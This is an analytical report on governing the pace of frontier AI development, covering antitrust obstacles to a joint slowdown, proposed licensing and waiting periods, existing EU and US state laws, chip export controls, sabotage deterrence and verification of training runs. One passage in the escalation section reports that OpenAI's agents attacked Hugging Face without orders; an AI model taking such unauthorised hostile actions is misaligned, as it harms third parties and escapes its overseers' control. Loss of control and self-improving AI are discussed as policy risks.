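Amodei's "race to the top" relies on imitation instead of an agreement. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says that after a few such conversations the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He stresses that the phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

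OpenAI's promise to match the embedded evaluators is a good example of what he means. Anthropic acted first, without a contract, and OpenAI, its closest competitor, followed within hours. The six-week delay has been copied less so far, since OpenAI responded with a proposal for everyone rather than a delay of its own. Imitation probably works best for precautions whose burden is small compared with the recruits, customers or reputation they bring in.

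Mowshowitz objects that by building ever more capable systems in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He believes that even the best company's precautions are inadequate, so raising the others to that level does little to justify going faster. He also doubts some of the evidence from recruiting, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices. Their praise could give other companies a false idea of how much those practices matter.

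His first objection depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Amodei thinks the overall record supports his strategy. There is no obvious way to settle this, because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic.

### Why a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

American competition (antitrust) law treats agreements between competitors to limit production much like price-fixing. If the four largest bakeries agreed to bake fewer loaves, customers would pay more for bread. Similarly, if the leading AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers would pay the same subscription for a worse product than competition would have given them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, says the central question for any collaboration is whether it is likely to hurt consumers. It gives restricting output and suppressing innovation as examples,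 and a joint slowdown would deliberately do both.

Good motives are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. It ruled that competitors can't justify an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

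Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

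The case rests on public statements. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint quotes Amodei as saying that coordination on pace would need a waiver, and Altman as saying that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs also treat the July petition as an early sign of coordination.

No court had ruled on these claims when the lawsuit was first reported, and they look difficult to prove. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and it isn't obvious that several chief executives praising the same essay amounts to one. They also have to show harm, but Anthropic released a better model four days after they filed, which makes it harder to argue that customers were paying for deliberately slow progress. Frequent releases may help the companies in court, although they also make the companies' talk of pacing less convincing.

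### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fear of being sued can stop companies from cooperating even if it is unfounded, and a lawsuit within a week of his essay suggests that this fear has some basis. Lehane said OpenAI did not need a waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both could be right, because Lehane was talking about safety cooperation, while Amodei also wanted to discuss limits on pace.

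The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Warning one another about an attack resembles the information-sharing already done in computer security. Shared safety tests are riskier, because large companies could design them to exclude small ones. A shared ceiling on capability is riskiest, because it directly limits the quality of the product. OpenAI's November proposal is of this last kind and gives governments no particular role.

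A bill from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. An exemption for sharing such information would not obviously protect an agreement among developers to slow down.

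Opponents think an antitrust exemption would mainly help the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The American Conservative predicts a cartel whose rules would crush new companies and might restrict open-source rivals. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms. An American exemption also wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, where, as Constantin notes, there is nobody to ask for a waiver.

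This suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily start discussing prices too. That would be harder if government officials attended the talks and published the results. Amodei asked for less than this, since he thought the government needed only to permit the talks.

Developers could try to avoid the problem by never making an agreement. Each could announce its own delay, let evaluators confirm it and watch whether the others respond. The pricing programs described earlier similarly kept prices high without communicating, which makes American law hard to apply to them. The same gap in the law could protect developers that slow down independently. But they would have to be careful about how they invited others to follow, because the plaintiffs in the California lawsuit use such invitations as evidence.

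### Who would remain outside

An agreement among the leading developers can gain them only as much time as their lead over those who don't join. Suppose the members are nine months ahead of an outsider and slow to half speed. The outsider catches up after 18 months, when the members have made nine months of normal progress. They have gained nine months for safety research, the same as their original lead. Stopping completely would also gain them nine months.

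Amodei hopes slowing down could provide an extra year or two. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely that long, so an agreement between American companies alone would probably not be enough. Chinese developers would also need to join the agreement or be slowed by other means, such as denying them chips.

Some supporters would also leave American followers free to catch up. A post preserved by The Code, a newsletter archive, defends Anthropic's preferred version of pacing against the charge that it protects incumbents. According to the post, this version would restrain the very best models but not companies that are behind, which would hurt the leaders' commercial interests and help their challengers. That is a good answer to the fear of a cartel, but a company eight months behind could deploy its system with as few precautions as it liked, because the agreement would not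 apply until the company reached the frontier.

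## Can national law restrain the others?

A national law can restrain developers who would never sign an agreement. It also stops careless domestic rivals from undercutting a careful company, because they have to take the same precautions. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the law imposes a penalty of 3 on any player who deploys early, and the penalty is certain to be applied. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

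| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A deploys** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

A now does better by holding back, no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore hold back and get 3 each, whereas without the law both would deploy and get 1 each. This gives a company that would have deployed a reason to support the law. The developer Karnofsky describes, which gets 4 when everybody deploys, is harder to restrain. Only a penalty above 4 makes it hold back no matter what its rivals do, and it would then get 3 instead of 4, so it will probably lobby against the law.

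Audits strengthen the deterrent by making the penalty more likely. A 10% chance of paying a fine of 10 has an expected cost of 1, which is too little to stop either company. If audits raise that chance to 50%, the expected cost rises to 5, which deters even Karnofsky's developer.

### Making the owner pay

Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused, which reduces the externality directly. But the deterrent can't exceed what the company is worth, which was only $1 trillion in the earlier example of a $100 trillion disaster.

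Compulsory insurance can partly solve this problem, because the company pays for the risk in advance. The company in that example earned $5 billion a month, faced a monthly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000 and refused to spend $2 billion a month on a precaution that would cut the risk tenfold. Suppose it must insure against harm to others, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The table shows the company's average monthly result after premiums and its own expected losses.

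| Compulsory cover | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $1 trillion | $3.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $10 trillion | −$6.0 billion | $1.9 billion |

Once the required cover exceeds about $1.2 trillion, the precaution pays for itself. But no private insurer could pay out $10 trillion, and none has the records to tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-10,000 one. A government could charge the premium itself, but it would find the risk just as hard to estimate. Insurance is therefore more useful for a large cyberattack than for a disaster that could ruin a country.

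In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, Amodei says companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obey new safety laws. This gives a company a reason to fix a danger the regulator missed. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone isn't enough.

### Stopping a system before it causes harm

A licence works even on a company with nothing to lose, because the company needs permission before it acts. It also adds a second judgement of whether the system is safe. In the earlier example, ten developers who each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a system safe produced a 40% chance of at least one bad deployment. If each also needed approval from an agency that independently passed one unsafe system in ten, that chance would fall to about 5%. The agency adds much less protection if it relies on the developers' own tests, because it will then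 tend to repeat their mistakes.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared AI in June 2026 with aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by a government agency or by private testers that the government licenses. The government could then block a model's release if it posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. His November essay went further, setting out five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), though hostile to the plan, summarises in some detail:

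| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | An agency or licensed testers examine models, and the government can block training as well as release |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outsiders access similar to an employee's |
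| Speed limit | Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model helps to improve later ones |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without matching safeguards |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. The agency could stop a training run even if the model posed no imminent danger, including runs for systems that a company never meant to sell.

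For the fifth principle, Amodei considered capping the computing power a company may use for capabilities research, but now prefers capability thresholds. Better safety work gains a developer nothing under a cap, but under a threshold it gets the developer permission sooner, so part of the safety tax also helps the developer move faster.

The principles would not all restrain followers equally. A threshold defined by what a model can do would stop a follower that reached it eight months after the leader. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier might not apply to that follower, because its model would only match one that already existed.

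### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei calling the wait a "control rod". In a nuclear reactor, control rods absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away. The wait would similarly delay when each new model starts to speed up work on the next.

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with help from its current one, and each new model makes the research twice as fast. With a 90-day wait, researchers keep using the best model whose waiting period has ended.

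| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| 2 | Day 180 | Day 225 |
| 3 | Day 210 | Day 285 |
| 4 | Day 225 | Day 330 |
| 5 | Day 232 | Day 360 |

Model 2 takes longer because the company spends the first 90 days after finishing model 1 working with its older model. People also get three months to study each model before it contributes to research. By the fifth model, the wait has gained them about 128 days.

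Even with the wait, the gap between models shrinks from 105 days to 30, and the company finishes model 3 before it may use model 2. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI argues in Common Dreams that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". But Amodei would let the agency lengthen the wait substantially, and his capability thresholds could stop the sequence. The result would depend on whether the agency acted before the gaps became too short for it to assess each model.

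Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that a wait of 60 to 90 days is a large share of the few months that separate American laboratories. But the law would bind those laboratories equally, so the leader would lose less of its domestic lead than if it waited voluntarily for the same time. It could still lose part of its lead over foreign developers.

The exception for safety research may be the weakest part of the rule. Work that helps a model follow instructions can also make it more useful, so a company could label much of its ordinary development as alignment research. An evaluator inside the company would have to judge which projects qualified.

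### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei's plan would let development continue whenever safeguards were good enough.

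The choice between them depends partly on whether anyone can tell if the safeguards are good enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably predict a model's dangers, so judging models one by one will give companies approval for dangerous work. This is a serious objection to the fifth principle, which requires the agency to match safeguards to dangers that nobody fully understands.

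A permanent ban has a measurement problem too, because officials would have to recognise that a model was about to surpass people before its developer finished training it. The temporary pause is easier to enforce, since a large training run needs a lot of chips and electricity. But it would give up or delay the benefits of AI, and Amodei rejects a pause partly for that reason. He also fears authoritarian states would get ahead. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party.

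### What governments can already compel

The strongest law in force is the EU AI Act, which has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

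Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model's availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of sales. Losing the European market would cost much more, so the power to order a withdrawal is probably the stronger deterrent. But the Act does not apply to a model that a company trains and uses only inside an American laboratory.

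California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also requires summaries of the risks from using models internally and protects employees who report dangers. Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, as another transparency law that Anthropic supported.

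These state laws give the public information, but they don't give officials a general power to stop a training run or a release. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. Companies can also easily meet a requirement for written plans on paper alone. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it follows in practice, and he expects that less willing companies could game such reports.

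The United States has no comparable federal law, but the government has intervened without one. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The AI Futures blog claims that the government could already require American companies to pace themselves, though a reader there objects that no law allows it. The June episode shows that officials can force a brief halt, but the power has no published standard, so developers cannot plan around it and their rivals cannot rely on it.

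### The federal attempt to override the states

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute, and that EPIC denies the FTC has the authority to override state laws.

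Pressure on states can work without a court victory. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill on frontier AI safety was "unfixable", and the bill then died (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado also replaced its broader AI law before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress could do more to weaken the state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed a three-year freeze, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws.

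That bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that state laws with stronger protections survive. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes, so the state laws still stood at the start of December 2026.

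### Would regulation protect the leader from competition?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator to benefit itself. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing federal testing to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects testing to delay models while China wins.

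He also argues that safety rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. The start-up might give up even if its system were safe.

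Much of this dispute is about which models the law should cover. A draft bill from Anthropic that circulated in October would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. Sacks conceded that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶, which partly addresses his complaint.

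But raising the threshold lets more followers escape the rule. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a developer could match a 10²⁷-operation model with 10²⁶ operations in about two years, and with 10²⁵ in about four. Distillation could shorten these times. A small company also has less to lose from a disaster, so exempting small companies removes the rule where liability deters least.

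A better design would use computing power only to decide which models need a quick check, and apply the expensive duties only to models with dangerous abilities. The government could pay for the first check, which would spare small firms most of the fixed cost.

Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who criticises Anthropic from the other side, says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an October draft. It would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. If this is the draft that Sacks attacked, both criticisms could be right, because a law can cover too many companies and still give the government too little power over them. Bullock's evidence also suggests testing Anthropic's sincerity by whether it supports a bill containing the five principles.

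An approval process also has to be designed to limit delay. Amodei himself says drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he partly blames excessive pessimism. A deadline would help, but Congress would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would let an untested model through, while automatic refusal would create the queue that Sacks fears.

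A government could also use its power to stop training as a way to punish a company it disliked. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam wrote in Freedom Bunker that Amodei says nothing about controlling the officials who hold the kill switch. This is unfair, because Amodei asks for a defined administrative process and, in June, asked for protection against political favouritism. Courts could review decisions, though a long appeal would either delay a safe model or leave a dangerous one in use.

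### A president who does not want to slow down

In September, President Trump dismissed calls for pacing by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". He has also argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He signed the White House Accord, but it is voluntary and creates no power to compel a developer.

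Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. That seems possible only after a serious accident or a marked change in Republican opinion.

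Trump's opposition is an obstacle to a federal law during his presidency, but it is not evidence about whether such a law would work. States can still pass their own laws, which can affect development beyond their borders because few companies would want to give up customers in California or New York. However, a state has fewer specialists than the federal government and would have to defend its law against federal lawsuits.

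### What a national law cannot reach

Publishing a model's weights limits what any national law can do about it. Before a domestic developer publishes a model, the law can require tests of how it behaves with its safeguards removed, and block publication if the results are bad. After publication, the government can order websites to take the files down and companies to stop using them, but it cannot delete every private copy. The Commission's power to recall a model therefore has little effect once thousands of people have downloaded it.

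Controlling the publication of model weights is also unpopular. Masnick (2026) reported in *ai safety* that most of the AI industry backed an open letter in July, organised by Nvidia, against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Small companies depend on open-weight models because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. A rule that applied only above a dangerous level of capability would not affect most of that use.

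Even a perfect American rule would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model. Hot Air reports that Chinese laboratories released weights for new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that some of these models cost American users a thirtieth as much as domestic alternatives. A ban on using them would restrain law-abiding businesses more than criminals, who could run a copy at home or abroad.

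Developers could also leave the country to avoid the rules. This would be less of a problem if the law applied to everyone who sells in the country, as the EU's does, because a company that moved would still have to comply to keep its customers there. It would also have to find chips, electricity and staff elsewhere. Moving would make more sense for a company that wanted to use its system internally, or whose new host government offered protection and money.

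Foreign developers that never needed American customers are the hardest to restrain. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and Chinese research institutions published a road map towards AI that improves its own successors, according to Hot Air. An American waiting period would not apply to them. Amodei and Mowshowitz reply that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China by other means, above all by restricting its access to chips. That could give American safety work more time, but American inspectors would still have no right to enter Chinese laboratories.

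## Can states restrain one another?

A government can't fine a foreign laboratory or send inspectors into it uninvited. It can try to deny a rival state the chips it needs, threaten to sabotage its most dangerous projects, or negotiate limits that both sides can check. Deterrence by sabotage is still mostly a theory, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and the two governments have begun to talk about AI accidents.

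### Why each side fears the other's lead

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for staying ahead of China. Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if their systems turned out to be safe, China could use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

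In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument incomplete, because a country can lead in model scores but trail in robotics, and it needs factories, minerals and energy to turn a better model into drones. He also says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that a Chinese system would remain an obedient weapon of the Chinese state.

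Other opponents of racing doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. A country with hundreds of nuclear warheads might still deter an attack by a state with much better AI. If so, winning is worth less than supporters of racing think, while racing increases the risk of an accident for both countries.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI cybersecurity model as weapons that threaten China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. Anyone in Beijing who believes him can justify a Chinese race in much the same terms as Amodei uses to justify an American one.

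Some safety measures may burden developers too little to affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's. If precautions used up a tenth of it, the United States would still have nine times as much as China. This is a good argument against opposing ordinary testing because of China, but it doesn't show whether the United States could pause for long without losing its lead.

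### What the chip controls cover

The United States introduced broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. It loosened them in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China.

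Those licences covered a lot of computing power. The training runs behind today's leading models use about 10²⁷ operations each. A run of that size would take 880,000 chips about 33 days if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what an H200 might manage in practice.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this loophole. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that supplies companies headquartered in China with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. At the speed assumed above, 760 H100s would take about a century to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, but 38 days to complete one of 10²⁴.

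The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and several other countries, with some exceptions. But it formally ends the Biden administration's controls on exporting the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce those controls, so the immediate effect is small.

Congress may soon turn more of the policy into law:

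| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking for advanced chips |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making machines |

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed agreed to include them in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. How much the bills would restrain the White House depends on their final wording. Kasanmascheff (2026) reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that an earlier version of the AI OVERWATCH Act gave Congress 30 days to block an export licence by enacting a joint resolution.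 A president could veto such a resolution, so that version would have been a much weaker restraint than a permanent ban.

The MATCH Act could matter most in the long run, because a country with good chip-making machines can import fewer chips. It would also be expensive for an ally. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

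### How chips still reach China

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He said Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is about right, the government's licences covered more than six times as many chips as smugglers moved that year.

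Enforcement has been slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out data centres, for suspected smuggling. According to Lau and colleagues, the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, after newspapers reported that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

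Location tracking would help detect smuggled chips. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a trusted computer in Singapore within two thousandths of a second, it must be within about 200 kilometres of that computer, so it can't be in Beijing. But this doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent it through a front company without moving it.

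### Do controls buy time or speed up the race?

Anthropic considers computing power China's main constraint and argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in export controls. If so, better controls would let American companies slow down for longer.

In the earlier example, companies nine months ahead of an outsider slowed to half speed, and the outsider caught up after 18 months. Suppose chip controls also cut the outsider to three-quarters of its normal speed. It would then need 36 months to catch up, and the leaders would gain 18 months for safety research instead of nine. If the leaders kept racing instead of slowing down, they would not gain this time, and the controls would only increase their lead.

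A US slowdown might also slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that less capable American models would give Chinese companies less to copy.

Huang objects to the controls mainly because they give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its own chips. A growing American lead could also create a military danger. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

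According to The New Indian Express, the lagging side in a KU Leuven race model stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises American policy for turning a general concern about misuse into an effort to slow one country.

China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before 2022, so lifting the controls would probably not end that effort. Selling it chips would give it more computing power immediately, while any delay to Huawei is uncertain. The controls therefore look useful to a leader that wants a year or two to improve safety. They are less useful as a permanent policy, because Chinese chips will improve and resentment of the controls may make an agreement harder to reach. China threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and it can restrict exports of minerals that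 American manufacturers need.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different source of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that a state will try to stop a rival from building a system that could dominate it. The threatened state could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks against data centres and power plants, and finally to missiles. If every state knows that its own project is this vulnerable, the paper argues, none will race for dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

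The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. As an invented example, suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state and a sabotaged one is worth minus 50. The threat then deters the bid only if sabotage has more than a two-thirds chance of working. A rival with an 80% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of then disabling it would succeed 64% of the time, which isn't enough. At 90% for each, it would succeed 81% of the time, and the bid would no longer be worth making.

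**Detection.** A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't see what is being trained inside, and the leading companies may keep their best models unreleased for months. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that a rival doesn't need perfect information, because states are good at spying on companies. That seems right for now. But better protection against theft, which Amodei and many others want, would also make it harder for a rival to see what a laboratory was doing, and this could weaken deterrence if it depends on mutual spying.

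**Thresholds.** Each side also has to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest setting the threshold at fully automated AI research that rapidly improves itself. But developers may reach that point gradually. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic while people still direct the most important work, and rivals may see no clear moment to attack in the next few years. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence has also worked with vague red lines, and that uncertainty can make states more cautious. Uncertainty helps less, though, when a rival advances in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

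**Dispersed data centres.** Bauschard notes that, on available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. If a project ran across ten sites and an attacker had an 80% chance of disabling each, it would disable all ten only about 11% of the time. Even then, copies of the model could survive elsewhere. The authors reply that sabotage only has to make the bid too slow to succeed, and that burying a data centre takes years, which gives rivals time to respond before it is finished. That reply holds for one hurried project, but a rich country that had planned for attacks might need only a few months to recover from each.

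**Escalation.** Missile strikes on a nuclear power's territory could start a nuclear war, so a government may doubt that its rival would launch them. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. Covert cyberattacks are less provocative, but a victim could mistake an accident for one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without orders from any government. If they had damaged a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected sabotage.

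Deterrence of this kind also does little to stop commercial followers. A company that deploys a careless product eight months after the leader isn't trying to dominate another state, so foreign governments would have little reason to risk a war over it. If the company has published the weights, destroying its data centre would not remove the copies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly accept this point, since they recommend chip tracking and tighter security to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and criminals.

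### What inspectors could check

An agreement could avoid some of these dangers if each side could tell whether the other was keeping it. Chips are the natural place to start, because few factories make the most advanced ones and large models need a lot of them. Verification could then proceed in five steps:

1. **Count the chips.** Inspectors record what the factories produce and follow each batch to its data centre. Location tracking helps them notice if chips move.
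2. **Look for power use.** Satellites and electricity records can reveal large sites that nobody has declared.
3. **Identify large training runs.** Training usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, whereas a much smaller group can answer a user's question. Inspectors can examine or limit the connections between groups.
4. **Visit the sites.** They compare the chips with the declared number, and attach seals or cameras to detect changes between visits.
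5. **Check records of computation.** The developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random and repeat the calculations on hardware they trust.

Yonadav Shavit described a system of this last kind in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). If a developer divides its records into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 50, inspectors who recheck 60 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. But this tests only the computation the developer declared, so the system relies on the chip count to rule out a second, secret run.

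The size of a run determines how easily inspectors could find it. The table assumes that a run lasts 90 days and that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 450 kilowatts |
| 10²² | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts |

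The largest run needs about as much power as a medium-sized power station produces. The next would fit in an ordinary data centre, and the smallest uses no more electricity than two or three kettles. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of finding a secret run as large as today's largest, but almost no chance of finding a small one unless they have a reliable record of where the chips are.

They would also struggle to tell what a declared data centre was doing. The New Indian Express observes that a site training a more advanced model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside could learn more, but their job is harder now that models learn partly by generating huge numbers of answers, as they also do for customers.

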